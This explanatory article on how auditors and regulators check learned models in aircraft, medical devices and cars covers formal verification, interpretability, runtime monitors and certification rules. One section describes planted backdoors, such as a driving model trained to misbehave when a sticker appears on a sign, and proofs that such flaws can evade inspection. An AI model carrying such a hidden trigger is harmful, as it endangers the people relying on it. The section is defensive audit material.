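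Auditors must also consider whether they can trust the verifier. Ladner and colleagues recorded at least one wrong answer or invalid counterexample from eight of the 13 tools, including one from the winner. The runner-up, which researchers had built in two months mainly by having an AI model write the code, had none. On one set of image networks, a tool called ACT reported 200 proofs out of 200, while no other tool reported more than 123. The organisers could penalise a false proof only if another tool found a counterexample, and the designers of that set had removed most of the pictures with easily found counterexamples. So ACT may have done very well or may have a bug. In the long term, the organisers want every tool to produce a proof that a separate program can check. Many verifiers also assume exact arithmetic, but the computer in a car rounds its results.

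For now, verification suits networks with a few inputs whose meanings are clear. The 2026 competition included control problems with two to six inputs. The properties covered every state of the system within set bounds, and the best tools settled all 12 checks. An auditor of an insulin-dosing network could reasonably ask for a proof that it never orders more than a certain dose when blood sugar is low.

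### Looking inside a runway-landing model

When nobody can state the property precisely enough to prove it, interpretability can still provide some evidence. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (Valentin, Beyer Bruvik and colleagues, Stanford, 2026) examines a model that finds the four corners of a runway in a camera image, so that ordinary geometry can calculate the aircraft's position. The runway may be less than ten pixels wide in the image, and an error of more than two pixels can shift the calculated position by hundreds of metres. On test images, the model's median error was 1.9 pixels, but its mean error was 4.4 because it did badly on a minority of difficult images.

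The researchers wanted to know whether the model relied on the runway itself, which they called content, or on incidental things such as colour and haze, which they called style. European aviation guidance calls for evidence about a model's internal representation of its situation, but leaves open how to produce that evidence for a neural network.

The model divides each image into 256 patches and converts each patch into 384 numbers, none of which means much by itself. The researchers used an algorithm to find 512 recurring patterns, called features, in these numbers. A weighted sum of eight features comes close to reproducing the numbers for a patch.

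The researchers' images came from four sources with different appearances, including a flight simulator and satellite maps. They classified a feature as content if it occurred about equally often in all four, and as style if it was concentrated in some of them. They set the dividing line at the median, so half the features counted as content by definition. They then looked at the patches in which a selection of features was strongest. Content features responded to runway markings, edges and horizons, and style features to textures and rendering flaws. About 82% of the weight in the model's final step was on content features.

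A high content score doesn't show that a model is accurate. The researchers also trained the same network from scratch, without the general image training that the main model had received first. This version's median error was much worse, at 3.2 pixels, but 80% of its weight was on content, which is statistically indistinguishable from the main model's 82%.

The study also used the features to build a runtime monitor. The monitor starts with low confidence in the model's answer and raises it for each feature on its list that it finds in the image. It needed only 34 of the 512 features, and 78% of those were content. These 34 were selected only for the monitor, so the landing model may use others.

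The monitor achieved an AUROC of 0.96. This means that, given one random image that contains the runway and one that does not, the monitor would give the image with the runway a higher score about 96% of the time. Guessing would achieve an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect monitor would achieve 1. An auditor can't tell from the AUROC how often the monitor would accept a bad image or reject a good one in flight, because that depends on the score the engineers require before they trust the model.

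The test was artificial, because the researchers cropped each image to either contain the whole runway or leave out all four corners. A missing runway is fairly easy to notice. A pilot would benefit more from a warning about fog or a taxiway that resembles a runway, and the study did not test the monitor separately on those.

Valentin and colleagues acknowledge several other gaps. If all four image sources share a quirk, such as clear skies, their method would classify as content a feature that responds to it. They also did not remove features one at a time to see whether the model's answer changed, so they have not shown that the features cause the answer. They studied only one task and one type of network. The work gives a reviewer something specific to inspect and question, but it does not come close to showing that the model is safe to land an aircraft.

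### What the training data and code add

The Stanford team needed the weights, but it also needed to know where each image came from. Outside-the-box information like this often makes other methods more useful. An auditor who learns that the training data contains few cyclists at night knows what to test next. The auditor can also check whether the test images were in the training data, since good results on those images mean little. The maker's own test reports show which failures the maker knew about and what it did about them, so the auditor can concentrate on what the maker did not test.

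Training code contains decisions that a person can read. One of the most important is the objective, the formula that determines how heavily training penalises each kind of error. Cen and Alur give the example of Facebook, whose formula for ranking posts around 2017 gave emoji reactions five times as much weight as likes. The company's data scientists later found that posts which attracted angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation, but the public did not learn of this until 2021. In a driving model's training code, an auditor could check how heavily the objective penalises failing to brake compared with braking unnecessarily, even when the car's own software has no braking rule to read.

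An auditor can also learn from the system's structure, even without the weights. Cen and Alur describe how X, formerly Twitter, published the structure of its recommendation system. The public learned from it that about half of the posts a user saw came from accounts the user did not follow. The structure of a driving system would show whether the model and its guard rely on the same camera.

None of this replaces running the model, because the same data and code can produce models that behave differently. The data may explain why a model performs badly with cyclists at night, but a model may still perform badly with them even if the data contains plenty of examples.

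### Flaws that somebody planted

An auditor may also face a fault that somebody has hidden on purpose. A dishonest employee or an intruder could train a driving model to behave normally unless a certain sticker appears on a road sign. Casper and colleagues note that ordinary test sets are unreliable for finding such flaws, and that access to the training data helps auditors check it for tampering. Access to the weights can help too, but in 2022 the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues proved, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that whoever trains certain kinds of model can plant flaws that no practical examination will find, even one that includes the weights.

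To guard against sabotage, an auditor therefore has to examine how the maker trained the model. This means checking who could change the data or the training code, whether the maker recorded fingerprints of both before training began, and whether the fingerprint of the resulting weights matches the model in the car. Training can create a gap like the one in the xz case, between what an outsider can read and what the product runs.

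The most thorough check would be to repeat the training under the auditor's control. To get exactly the same weights, the auditor would need the same data, code and random numbers, and computers that perform the calculations the same way. Ideally, the auditor would choose the random numbers before the original training, so that the maker could not select convenient ones. For a large model, a full repeat would cost about as much as the first run, so auditors could probably do it only for small models or for part of the training.

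In most cars and medical devices, sabotage is probably a smaller danger than ordinary mistakes, which caused the failures at Uber, Cruise and Waymo. A simple guard such as openpilot's panda offers some protection against both.

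## How do aviation authorities replace line-by-line checking?

Companies normally get aircraft software approved by following DO-178C, a 2011 standard that both the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) accept. DO-178C works by making code auditable, so the agencies have had to look for another method for learned models.

### How DO-178C makes code auditable

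The developer starts with written requirements, breaks them into more detailed ones, and writes code to meet those. The developer also records which code implements each requirement, so an auditor can trace a requirement to its code or a line of code back to its requirement. If a line has no requirement behind it, the developer has to justify it or remove it.

*Functional Requirements-Based Automated Testing for Avionics* (2017) describes two steps of testing. The developer first writes tests from the requirements and checks that they cover every requirement. A tool then records which parts of the code ran during those tests. If some code never ran, a test or a requirement may be missing, or the code may do something that nobody asked for.

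The worse a failure would be, the more of the code the tests must exercise. The last column of this table shows where EASA's 2024 guidance would initially allow learned components.

| Level | Worst effect of a failure | What the tests must exercise | Learned components |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic, usually the loss of the aircraft | Every statement, every branch, and every condition's separate effect | No |
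| B | Hazardous, such as a few deaths or serious injuries | Every statement and every branch | No |
| C | Major, such as injuries or a much heavier workload for the crew | Every statement | Yes |
| D | Minor | No set share of the code | Yes |

The level A rule is called modified condition/decision coverage, or MC/DC. Suppose that software allows reverse thrust, which slows an aircraft after landing, if the wheels are carrying weight or spinning, and the pilot has pulled a lever. Four tests satisfy MC/DC:

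| Test | Weight on wheels | Wheels spinning | Lever pulled | Reverse thrust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | No | Yes | Allowed |
| 2 | No | No | Yes | Blocked |
| 3 | No | Yes | Yes | Allowed |
| 4 | Yes | No | No | Blocked |

Tests 1 and 2 take both branches, which is enough for level B. But if the programmer had forgotten the condition about spinning wheels, the software would still pass both. It would fail test 3, which differs from test 2 only in that condition. MC/DC catches such mistakes without requiring tests of all eight combinations.

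### One test can cover a whole network

The two-neuron network that illustrated formal verification shows why this breaks down:

h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂)

h₂ = max(0, x₁ − x₂)

y = h₁ − h₂

A program that runs this network needs only a few lines. It goes through the neurons one by one, multiplies the inputs by the stored weights, adds up the results, and, in the first layer, replaces a negative sum with zero. If we test it with x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 2, the program keeps the first neuron's sum, which is 3, and replaces the second neuron's sum, which is −1, with zero. The output is 3. This single test runs every line and takes both branches. Because each decision in the program has only one condition, the test also satisfies MC/DC.

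Suppose the last weight had the wrong sign, so that y = h₁ + h₂. The test would still give 3, because h₂ is zero. But for x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 1, the correct network gives 2 and the faulty one gives 4. If y were a steering command, the aircraft would turn twice as hard as it should, and a test with 100% coverage would have missed the fault. A network with millions of weights can run on much the same few lines of code. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, engineers at three aerospace companies, also notes that one test case can achieve full coverage.

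Tracing requirements doesn't work either, since no single weight has a meaning of its own that an auditor could match to a requirement.

Researchers have tried to define coverage for neurons. *Testing Deep Neural Networks* (2018) adapted MC/DC so that tests must show how neurons in one layer affect those in the next. *Quantitative Projection Coverage for Testing ML-enabled Autonomous Systems* (2018) argued that a condition in ordinary code describes a situation, such as weight on the wheels, but nobody can decide in advance what a neuron will mean. Tests could therefore exercise every neuron and still miss important situations. The paper proposed measuring how well the data covers those situations instead, and EASA has taken a similar approach.

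### EASA's learning assurance, step by step

EASA replaces line-by-line checking with "learning assurance", which it describes in Issue 2 of its Concept Paper on machine learning (March 2024). The company seeking approval must justify confidence that it has found and corrected errors in the learning process, and that the resulting component will perform well enough on inputs that were not in its training data.

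Engineers often draw ordinary development as a V, with requirements leading down to code on the left and tests leading back up on the right. EASA's process joins two Vs into a W. The first V covers data, training and testing the trained model. The second covers the version that goes into the aircraft. DO-178C still applies to the surrounding code and to the program that runs the network.

The company first lists the operating conditions in which the model must work and gives each a range. For a camera that helps pilots land, these might include weather, time of day, distance from the runway, image brightness and blur from vibration. Some ranges depend on others. The model's ranges may be narrower than the aircraft's, for example if the aircraft can fly in fog that the model cannot handle, so the company must specify how the system will detect inputs outside the model's range. Specialists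 review whether the list is correct and complete.

**Data requirements.** Next, the company states how accurate the data and its labels must be, where the data may come from, and how to protect it from corruption. It divides the data into a training set, a validation set for comparing versions of the model, and a test set for the final checks. In safety-related uses, the test set must not share any data points with the other two.

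The data must also cover the operating conditions. One way to check is to divide the conditions into boxes, such as "light fog, at dusk, within two kilometres", and count the examples in each. Ten conditions with four ranges each make 4¹⁰ boxes, or about a million, and many will probably be empty. Some things don't fit into boxes. EASA concedes that nobody can list every possible background in an image, and it expects most completeness checks to need a lot of expert judgement.

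The company records the network's structure, the objective, how the starting weights were chosen, and how the errors changed during training. It must provide evidence that training is reproducible. It must also quantify how much worse the model could perform in service than in development, which has proved very hard. EASA does not currently accept models that keep learning after installation.

To verify the trained model, the company runs it on the test set and checks the results against its requirements. It then tests the model with small disturbances such as sensor noise, with snow and fog, with inputs from outside the operating conditions, and with inputs designed to fool it. EASA suggests formal proofs for some of this work but considers them limited, for now, to small regions around particular inputs. If the company changes the training data because the model did badly, it may need a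 new test set, since the old one has influenced the design.

The company must also show that it has evaluated performance for every pair of operating conditions. In the example with ten conditions, there are 720 pairs of ranges, and a few dozen well-chosen tests can include them all. This is far more practical than testing a million combinations, but it could miss a failure that needs three conditions at once, such as fog, low sun and a wet runway.

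Companies usually train models on powerful computers and then convert them to run on the smaller ones in aircraft, often with less precise numbers. The company must identify each change and show that it has not harmed the model. It runs the original model's test set on the installed version, explains any difference in the results, and repeats the tests with noise and bad weather. It also tests the model with the actual sensors. EASA notes that existing guidance does not cover some features of graphics processors, which often run neural networks.

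While in use, the system must record data so that the company can watch for declining performance and investigators can reconstruct an accident, as the NTSB did in Tempe. A company that wants to use an approved model at another airport or on a different onboard computer has to repeat some of the earlier steps.

### What explanation EASA asks for

EASA distinguishes between two kinds of explainability. Development explainability is for engineers, certification staff and accident investigators, who need detailed information about how inputs affect outputs and where the model performs badly. Stanford's study of a runway-landing model was an attempt to provide this kind of evidence. Operational explainability is for pilots and air traffic controllers, who need less detail but need it in time to act and in a form they can understand during a flight.

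EASA asks companies to open the black box "as much as practicable", but does not require them to explain every weight. It accepts that they may not always succeed, in which case they may have to reduce the remaining risk in some other way. *MAA RN 2025 04* (2025), from Britain's Military Aviation Authority, refers to one option, a runtime guard developed by conventional methods, whose code an auditor can check line by line.

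### The guarantee that large networks cannot yet offer

The demand for a number is called a generalisation bound. It limits the gap between a model's error rate in development and its error rate in service. EASA gives a classic formula from statistical learning theory. With a probability of at least 1 − δ,

gap < √((d × ln(2N/d) + ln(1/δ)) / N)

where N is the number of training examples and d measures how flexible the type of model is. More precisely, d is the largest number of examples that such a model could sort into two classes in every possible way. The more flexible the model, the more easily it can memorise its training examples without learning anything that applies to new ones.

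For a simple model with d = 100, a million training examples and δ = 0.01, the formula gives a gap of at most about 3 percentage points, which could be a useful guarantee. For a network with d = 1,000,000 and the same number of examples, the gap could be as large as 83 points, so the company could promise almost nothing. To bring the gap back to 3 points, it would need about 10 billion examples. EASA acknowledges that these bounds are often too loose for large networks unless the company has an unreasonable amount of data.

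It suggests using a large test set in the meantime. A standard statistical formula shows that with 10,000 independent test images, there is at most a 1% chance that the true error rate is more than about 1.5 percentage points above the measured one. This holds for a model of any size, but only if the test images are a fair sample of what the camera will see in service, which is hard to establish. The result is also far too coarse for functions where authorities tolerate only about one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours.

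### What the rules cover in late 2026

EASA classifies AI by how much authority it has. At Level 1, the system assists a person, who makes the decisions and carries them out. At Level 2, the system can choose and carry out actions itself, but a person oversees it and can override it at any time. At Level 3, the system has full authority, and a person either monitors it remotely or is not involved.

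These levels are separate from the A to D scale, which measures the harm a failure could do. Issue 2 covers Levels 1 and 2, but EASA said it would initially reject learned components in functions at level A or B. It also ruled out giving a learned component a lower level than the function around it.

Issue 2 is not binding, although EASA uses it in individual approvals. EASA took a first step toward binding rules in November 2025 with Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, a response to the European Union's AI Act. It proposes general requirements for assurance, human factors and ethics at Levels 1 and 2. A second proposal will apply them to particular areas of aviation. In September 2026, *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported that comments on the first proposal had closed in March, and that EASA had neither responded to them nor issued the second proposal.

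In June 2026, EASA (2026) released a proposed Issue 3 of the Concept Paper, which explores Level 3 for the first time. It also adds reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, and symbolic AI, which uses explicit rules and logic. The comment period ended on 12 August.

Industry is writing its own standard, with regulators taking part. EUROCAE, which develops European standards for aviation equipment, calls it ED-324, and its American partner SAE calls it ARP6983. The standard follows a similar W-shaped process. According to *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation to the FAA by SAE International and EUROCAE, the first ballot on the draft drew about 1,800 comments. The first edition will cover only models that learn from labelled examples and stop learning before installation, in functions no more critical than level C. The committee was aiming for June 2026, but EUROCAE's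 *WG-114 Artificial Intelligence* page still lists ED-324 as a draft, with a target date of 31 December 2026.

| Document | What it covers | Standing |
|---|---|---|
| Concept Paper, Issue 2 (March 2024) | Levels 1 and 2 | Non-binding guidance, in use |
| NPA 2025-07 (November 2025) | General rules for Levels 1 and 2 | Proposal |
| Concept Paper, proposed Issue 3 (June 2026) | Adds Level 3 and more kinds of AI | Draft guidance |
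| Second rule proposal | Rules for particular areas of aviation | Unpublished as of September 2026 |
| ED-324/ARP6983 | Development process up to level C | Draft |

### The FAA starts with individual projects

The FAA has no equivalent of the Concept Paper. Its 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* sets out principles, which are to use existing approval methods wherever they work, begin with low-risk functions, and hold designers responsible instead of treating AI as if it were a person. The roadmap also distinguishes "learned" AI, which stays fixed after training, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing in service. The FAA will consider learned AI first.

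When a project raises a question that existing rules do not answer, the FAA and the company settle it in a document called an issue paper. Bezzecchi and two colleagues, including Darren Cofer of Collins Aerospace, describe this process for a Collins network that recommends a cruising altitude to the pilot, who decides whether to follow the advice. Collins gave the FAA a description of the network and its operating conditions, an account of the training data and process, and test results. Collins and the FAA then agreed on how such evidence could satisfy the existing rules.

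This is a useful precedent, but it doesn't address the hardest problem. The function was at level D, where DO-178C sets no coverage target even for ordinary code, so neither side had to find a substitute. A slower conventional algorithm could also do the network's job, so engineers can compare the two. They could do the same with the University of Virginia's insulin network, but not with a model that recognises runways on camera.

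Neither agency appears to have approved a learned component for a function at level A or B. Bezzecchi and colleagues expected EASA's first formal approvals by the end of 2025, but EASA's limits would have restricted them to level C or below. The committee behind ED-324 has not agreed on how to handle levels A and B.

### Too demanding, or aimed at the wrong thing?

Some critics doubt that companies can do what EASA asks. Werner (2026) argues in *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* that how to achieve the objectives remains an open question, because EASA does not specify tools or processes. EASA partly agrees. It warns in its Concept Paper that current technology may fall short of some objectives, and it cites the lack of accepted methods as a reason for excluding levels A and B. That seems an honest way to handle a demand nobody can yet meet,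 provided EASA does not quietly relax the demand later to let more critical systems through.

The FAA thinks the draft of ED-324 pays too much attention to how a company develops a model and too little to the model installed in the aircraft. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the FAA wants companies to set requirements for properties of the finished model, such as its expected error, the statistical confidence in its output, and how much that output changes when the input changes slightly. The company would then provide evidence that the deployed system meets each requirement.

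The FAA has the stronger argument on one point, because a well-documented process can still produce a bad model. But measurements of the finished model also have gaps, which records of the process help to fill. ED-324 also includes tests of the trained model, so the disagreement is mostly about how much weight to give each kind of evidence.

Manufacturers worry more about having to meet different demands from two agencies. Bezzecchi and colleagues, who work for companies that would pay for the duplicated work, say the cost could keep learned models out of aircraft altogether. In June 2026 the FAA and EASA announced that their leaders would regularly review the agencies' joint work on certification and flight deck automation (Ryan, 2026, *FAA, EASA To Streamline Advanced Aviation Approvals*).

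### Who sees the evidence

A company shows its evidence to the authority, and the public normally sees little of it. Anyone can read EASA's objectives, but not the training data or test results that a company submits to meet them. Even other manufacturers can find it hard to learn what an authority accepted, so Bezzecchi and colleagues want the agencies to publish more detailed issue papers for common uses of AI. In the United States, the FAA also authorises some manufacturers' employees, who are not outside auditors, to do part of the checking on its behalf.

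How much the authority should see is also unsettled. In a paper for a September 2026 conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) suggests that the authorities ask what expertise, documents, audit access and test evidence they need, and which parts may require an independent assessment, but it leaves the answers to them. An authority that receives only a company's summary of its tests has to take much of the W-shaped process on trust, while one with the weights and the test data can run the model itself.

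## How do medical and road regulators judge models they cannot read?

Aviation authorities still keep learned models out of the functions where a failure would be most deadly, but medical and road regulators already allow them. The FDA has authorised more than 1,500 devices with an AI component, according to MedTech Dive, including software that looks for strokes and tumours in medical scans. Driverless taxis carry passengers in several American cities, although no federal agency approved the software that drives them.

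### What a device maker shows the FDA

The FDA sorts devices into three classes by risk. For Class III, which includes pacemakers, the maker normally has to supply clinical evidence that the device is safe and effective. Nearly all AI devices so far have been in a lower class and have taken an easier route called 510(k). Under 510(k), the maker shows that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale, which need not contain a learned model.

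The FDA's January 2025 draft guidance, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, recommends that makers of AI devices describe in their submissions the model's inputs, outputs and structure, how they trained it, and how they chose the threshold at which a score becomes an alarm. The threshold is one number a reviewer can question directly. In stroke detection, a lower threshold catches more strokes but also sends more healthy patients for urgent checks.

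The maker also explains where its data came from, who labelled it and how closely the patients resemble those who will use the device in the United States. It has to keep the test data separate from the training data, and the FDA prefers test data from different hospitals. Otherwise a model may do well on the test by relying on one hospital's scanner or habits, which won't help it elsewhere.

The FDA wants results for separate groups of patients as well as an overall score, because an average can hide a serious weakness. Suppose a test includes 500 people who have a disease, 450 scanned on one type of machine and 50 on another. The model finds the disease in 432 of the first group and 38 of the second. It catches 94% of cases overall, but 96% in the first group and 76% in the second. Because the second group has only 50 patients, its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 63% to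 86%. A reviewer who sees these figures can ask for more patients or restrict the device to the first machine.

Under the draft, labelling should also tell users that the device contains AI, which patients the maker tested it on, how well it performed and what its known limits are. The FDA encourages makers to plan how they will monitor performance after release, since new scanners or a change in the patient population can make a model less accurate even if its weights have not changed.

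Encouraging monitoring without requiring it may not be enough. RAPS's *Industry groups call for changes to FDA's guidance* quotes one group's complaint that the FDA did not require monitoring or clearly outline mechanisms such as third-party audits. The American Medical Association was more positive and urged the agency to finish the guidance, mainly because it would give doctors better information about the devices they use.

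The FDA still hasn't finished the guidance. *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* put it on the "B-list" of documents the agency publishes if it has the resources. The agency moved it to the top-priority list for fiscal 2027, which began in October 2026, according to Taylor (2026) in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*. The final guidance would not be legally binding, but makers who want a smooth review tend to follow such documents.

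### When the FDA looks at code

The FDA does not routinely ask for source code. Its 2023 guidance on device software calls for a description of the software, its requirements, a risk analysis, a diagram of how the parts fit together, test results and a list of known bugs. If a failure could kill or seriously injure someone, the maker also submits the detailed design. Reviewers can learn from these documents what the maker meant the code to do, but not whether the code does it.

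The agency can go further in an investigation. In 2008, Raoul Jetley and Paul Jones, engineers at the FDA's laboratory, described how investigators could run static analysis on a device's source code, as NASA later did with Toyota's. Static analysis suits the ordinary software in an infusion pump but would reveal much less about a learned model, and the agency does not ask makers for weights in its January 2025 draft.

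In Casper and colleagues' terms, the FDA mostly works from outside-the-box material that the maker selects and the results of black-box tests that the maker runs. The agency can ask follow-up questions and refuse to authorise the device. But it does not normally run the model on patients of its own choosing, and such tests are the main thing an outside auditor could add.

### Approving changes in advance

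A maker that significantly changes an authorised device usually has to apply again. This is awkward for makers of learned models, who may want to retrain them every few months. In 2022 Congress allowed the FDA to approve planned changes in advance, and the agency's final guidance of August 2025 describes how this works for AI.

The maker submits a predetermined change control plan with three parts. The first lists the intended changes. The second explains how the maker will collect data, retrain the model, test it and install the update. The third assesses the risks and benefits. If the new version passes the tests in the plan, the maker can release it without another application.

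One of the FDA's examples is software that monitors the vital signs of intensive-care patients and raises an alarm when they become unstable. Its maker wants to retrain the model to reduce false alarms while catching at least as many real emergencies, and the plan can cover that change. If the maker later wants the software to predict instability before it begins, it has to apply again because that is a new use.

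Reviewers who can't read the model can still read the maker's plan for retraining it, which contains ordinary instructions and pass marks. They should check how often the plan lets the maker reuse the same test patients. If a retrained model that is no better than the old one has a 5% chance of passing by luck, a maker who tries ten independent versions has about a 40% chance that at least one will pass (1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40). Somebody also needs to check afterwards that the maker followed the plan, and the public normally sees only a summary of it.

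### What reaches patients anyway

*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Branden Lee and colleagues, 2025) checked 950 AI devices that the FDA had authorised by November 2024 against the agency's recall records. Sixty of the devices, or about 6%, accounted for 182 recalls. The most common reason was a wrong diagnosis or measurement. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation, which suggests that makers could have found many of the faults before release.

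Recalls were more common for devices whose makers had reported no clinical validation, but that does not prove that validation would have prevented them. Publicly traded companies made about half of the devices but accounted for more than 90% of the recalls. They may sell more devices and so have more chances to discover a fault, or they may be under pressure to release products early. A recall of an AI device can also result from a fault in the surrounding code or hardware rather than in the model.

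*How medical AI devices are evaluated* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2021) reviews the public summaries for 130 authorised AI devices. The makers of 126 devices reported only retrospective studies, in which they ran the model on old records. Ninety-three devices had no publicly reported test at more than one site, and only 17 had reported results for different demographic groups. Among the 71 summaries that gave a sample size, the median was 300 patients.

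To show why the number of sites matters, Wu and colleagues built their own models to detect a collapsed lung on chest X-rays, training each one on images from a single hospital system. The models did noticeably worse on images from the other hospitals. An FDA reviewer who saw results from only one site could not have known the size of that drop.

Reporting did not improve much. In *A scoping review of reporting gaps in FDA-approved AI medical devices* (2024), Muralidharan and colleagues examined the summaries of 692 devices and found that 3.6% of the summaries included the race or ethnicity of the test patients. Chouffani El Fassi and colleagues (2024) searched for published clinical validation of 521 devices and found none for 226 of them (43%).

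The FDA may have seen evidence that these researchers did not, because manufacturers file confidential material that never appears in the public summaries. The studies therefore tell us more about what outsiders can't check than about what the agency failed to ask. This difference matters little to a hospital deciding whether to buy a device.

Hospitals can sometimes test a model themselves. Epic, whose software manages patient records in much of the United States, supplied hospitals with a model that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The FDA had not reviewed it. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) compared the model's scores with what happened in 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital. At a threshold within Epic's recommended range, the model raised an alarm in 18% of all stays but missed 67% of the 2,552 sepsis cases. Only about 12% of its alarms were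 correct. Its AUROC was 0.63, compared with 0.76 to 0.83 reported by Epic and 0.5 for guessing.

The Michigan team needed patient records and permission to use the product, but not the model's weights. The sepsis model was a fairly simple statistical formula that an expert could have read if Epic had published it, so inspection was prevented mainly by secrecy, not complexity.

### The FDA's questions about generative AI

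Generative models, which produce text or images, are harder to test than models that give a score. A patient can describe chest pain in many ways, and the model may give a different answer to the same description the next day. The FDA had not authorised any device that uses a generative model when MedTech Dive reported on the agency's plans in autumn 2026.

On 18 August 2026 the FDA released a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, with 26 questions for the public. It says that it is neither draft nor final guidance, and that the agency hasn't decided whether its ideas would need new legal powers. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) says formal policy could be months or years away. The main guidance took years to follow a similar 2019 paper on AI devices.

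The FDA proposes to judge risk on two scales: how much harm a wrong output could do, and how independently the software acts. The second scale runs from giving information, to telling someone to act, to acting under a clinician's supervision, to full autonomy. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) contrasts software that estimates a patient's future risk of heart trouble with software that tells the patient to seek emergency care.

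The agency borrows its approach to evidence from the way medicine assesses doctors, who take exams and then practise under supervision. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) explains the two stages. A maker would first test the device on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or cases. It would then confirm the results in conditions closer to real care, for example by running the device on current patients without showing its answers to their doctors, or by having actors play patients.

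Lenz, an expert on device regulation, points out that a maker needs to decide what counts as a pass before testing, but the FDA does not discuss how to derive those criteria for a device whose answers vary. This seems the most important criticism of the proposal. A benchmark with 10,000 questions is of little use if nobody can justify why 95% is good enough or identify which of the other 500 answers could be fatal.

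Many makers will build their devices on another company's general-purpose model. The FDA would evaluate the finished device, but it also suggests that the model's developer could voluntarily file confidential information with the agency. According to Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper*, the filing could include the model's architecture, the origin of its training data and commitments about updates. A lawyer quoted by MedTech Dive compares this to a capsule maker telling the FDA what is in its capsule without telling the drug company. Filing would not amount to approval of the model, as Applied Clinical Trials (2026) notes, and the device maker would still have to prove that its product is safe.

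Under that arrangement, the regulator could know more than the device maker, who might know very little about the model at the centre of its product. But a voluntary file contains only what the developer chooses to include. It would also be out of date as soon as the developer changed the model, unless the developer had promised to report changes.

### Less certainty before sale, more monitoring after

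The FDA has asked whether it should accept more uncertainty about a generative AI device before sale if the maker monitors it closely afterwards. For monitoring, the agency mentions repeated benchmarks, clinician review of output samples, and checks for declining performance.

Some arithmetic shows what is at stake. Suppose a maker tests a device on 300 patients, the median in the summaries Wu and colleagues read, and sees no dangerous error. The true error rate p could still be as high as the value at which 300 clean results in a row would be only 5% likely:

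(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 1%.

If doctors then use the device on 100,000 patients, up to about 1,000 could receive a dangerous answer. Monitoring would limit the damage only if somebody recognised the errors and reported them quickly.

Lenz doubts that the FDA will go through with the exchange, because the agency allowed for something similar in earlier guidance but has been reluctant to use it. The FDA is already trying a version, though, in a pilot programme called TEMPO, which lets companies collect data from real use without first getting authorisation. One participant, Limbic, provides cognitive behavioural therapy over the phone with an AI voice.

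The FDA's consultation closed on 19 October, after patients, care providers and device companies had sent hundreds of comments (Reuter, 2026, *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*). One dispute is over who should be responsible for a device's performance. Groups representing care providers want it to be technology companies, which they consider best equipped to evaluate their own tools (Vaidya, 2026, *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*). The telehealth group ATA Action also wants manufacturers to be accountable, and favours pre-approved change plans and supervised trials run jointly with the states (Pennic, 2026, *ATA Action Responds to FDA on Generative AI Medical Devices*).

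Providers are right that the maker knows the model best, but the Michigan study shows why the maker's evaluation can't be the only one. Epic's own figures were much better than those from a hospital with no stake in the product.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) objects to the word "competency" because it suggests that a device has general ability like a doctor's. The Chamber would prefer tests of defined tasks, such as recognising when a patient needs urgent care, and wants makers to report where the device is unreliable. It also wants objective criteria for placing a device on the two scales, so that makers of similar products don't classify them differently. It asks the FDA to count both errors that send people to hospital needlessly and errors that fail to send them when they need to go.

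Testing by task also makes sense for auditors, because outsiders can repeat a test of a defined task. They would need a definition of "competency" before they could repeat a test of it.

People disagree more about monitoring. MedTech Dive reports that in an earlier consultation on how AI devices perform in use, the industry group AdvaMed opposed "duplicative or prescriptive" new requirements and argued that existing quality rules already provide strong checks. Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, thinks monitoring standards are too loose. In her experience, vendors do not always keep their products working well.

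Even strict rules would not cover some of the software people rely on. The FDA does not currently oversee general chatbots that people consult about their health, a use that Owens considers one of the more dangerous for the technology.

### American cars need no approval

A carmaker in the United States does not need a regulator's permission to sell a new car model. Under a 1966 law, it certifies that its cars meet federal safety standards, and NHTSA buys some to check. The standards cover things such as brakes, lights and crash protection, but none includes a test of whether software is fit to drive without a human. The closest is a 2024 rule on automatic emergency braking, which requires cars to pass track tests with other vehicles and dummy pedestrians. States can add their own conditions, and California requires permits for driverless taxis.

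NHTSA mostly acts after something has gone wrong. If it finds a defect that poses an unreasonable risk to safety, it can order a recall, though companies usually recall their cars before it does. Since 2021 it has also required companies to report certain crashes that involve automated driving. It can demand documents and question the company. In the Toyota case it also got outside experts into the company's code, but that was an exceptional effort, made while Congress and the public were pressing for answers.

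In January 2025 NHTSA proposed AV STEP, a voluntary programme that would have come closer to an audit. Independent assessors would have examined each participating company's safety management and its safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a given use. The agency did not adopt the programme that year and turned instead to changing standards written for cars with human drivers, such as those for windscreen wipers, so that companies could more easily build cars without manual controls.

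Congress has considered a stronger requirement. The SELF DRIVE Act of 2026, which a House subcommittee approved in February, would make companies prepare a safety case for an automated driving system. It would also let each company exempt up to 90,000 cars a year from existing standards, up from 2,500. If the bill has not become law when the present Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it will lapse, and its supporters will have to reintroduce it under Democratic majorities.

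### The United Nations route: approval before use

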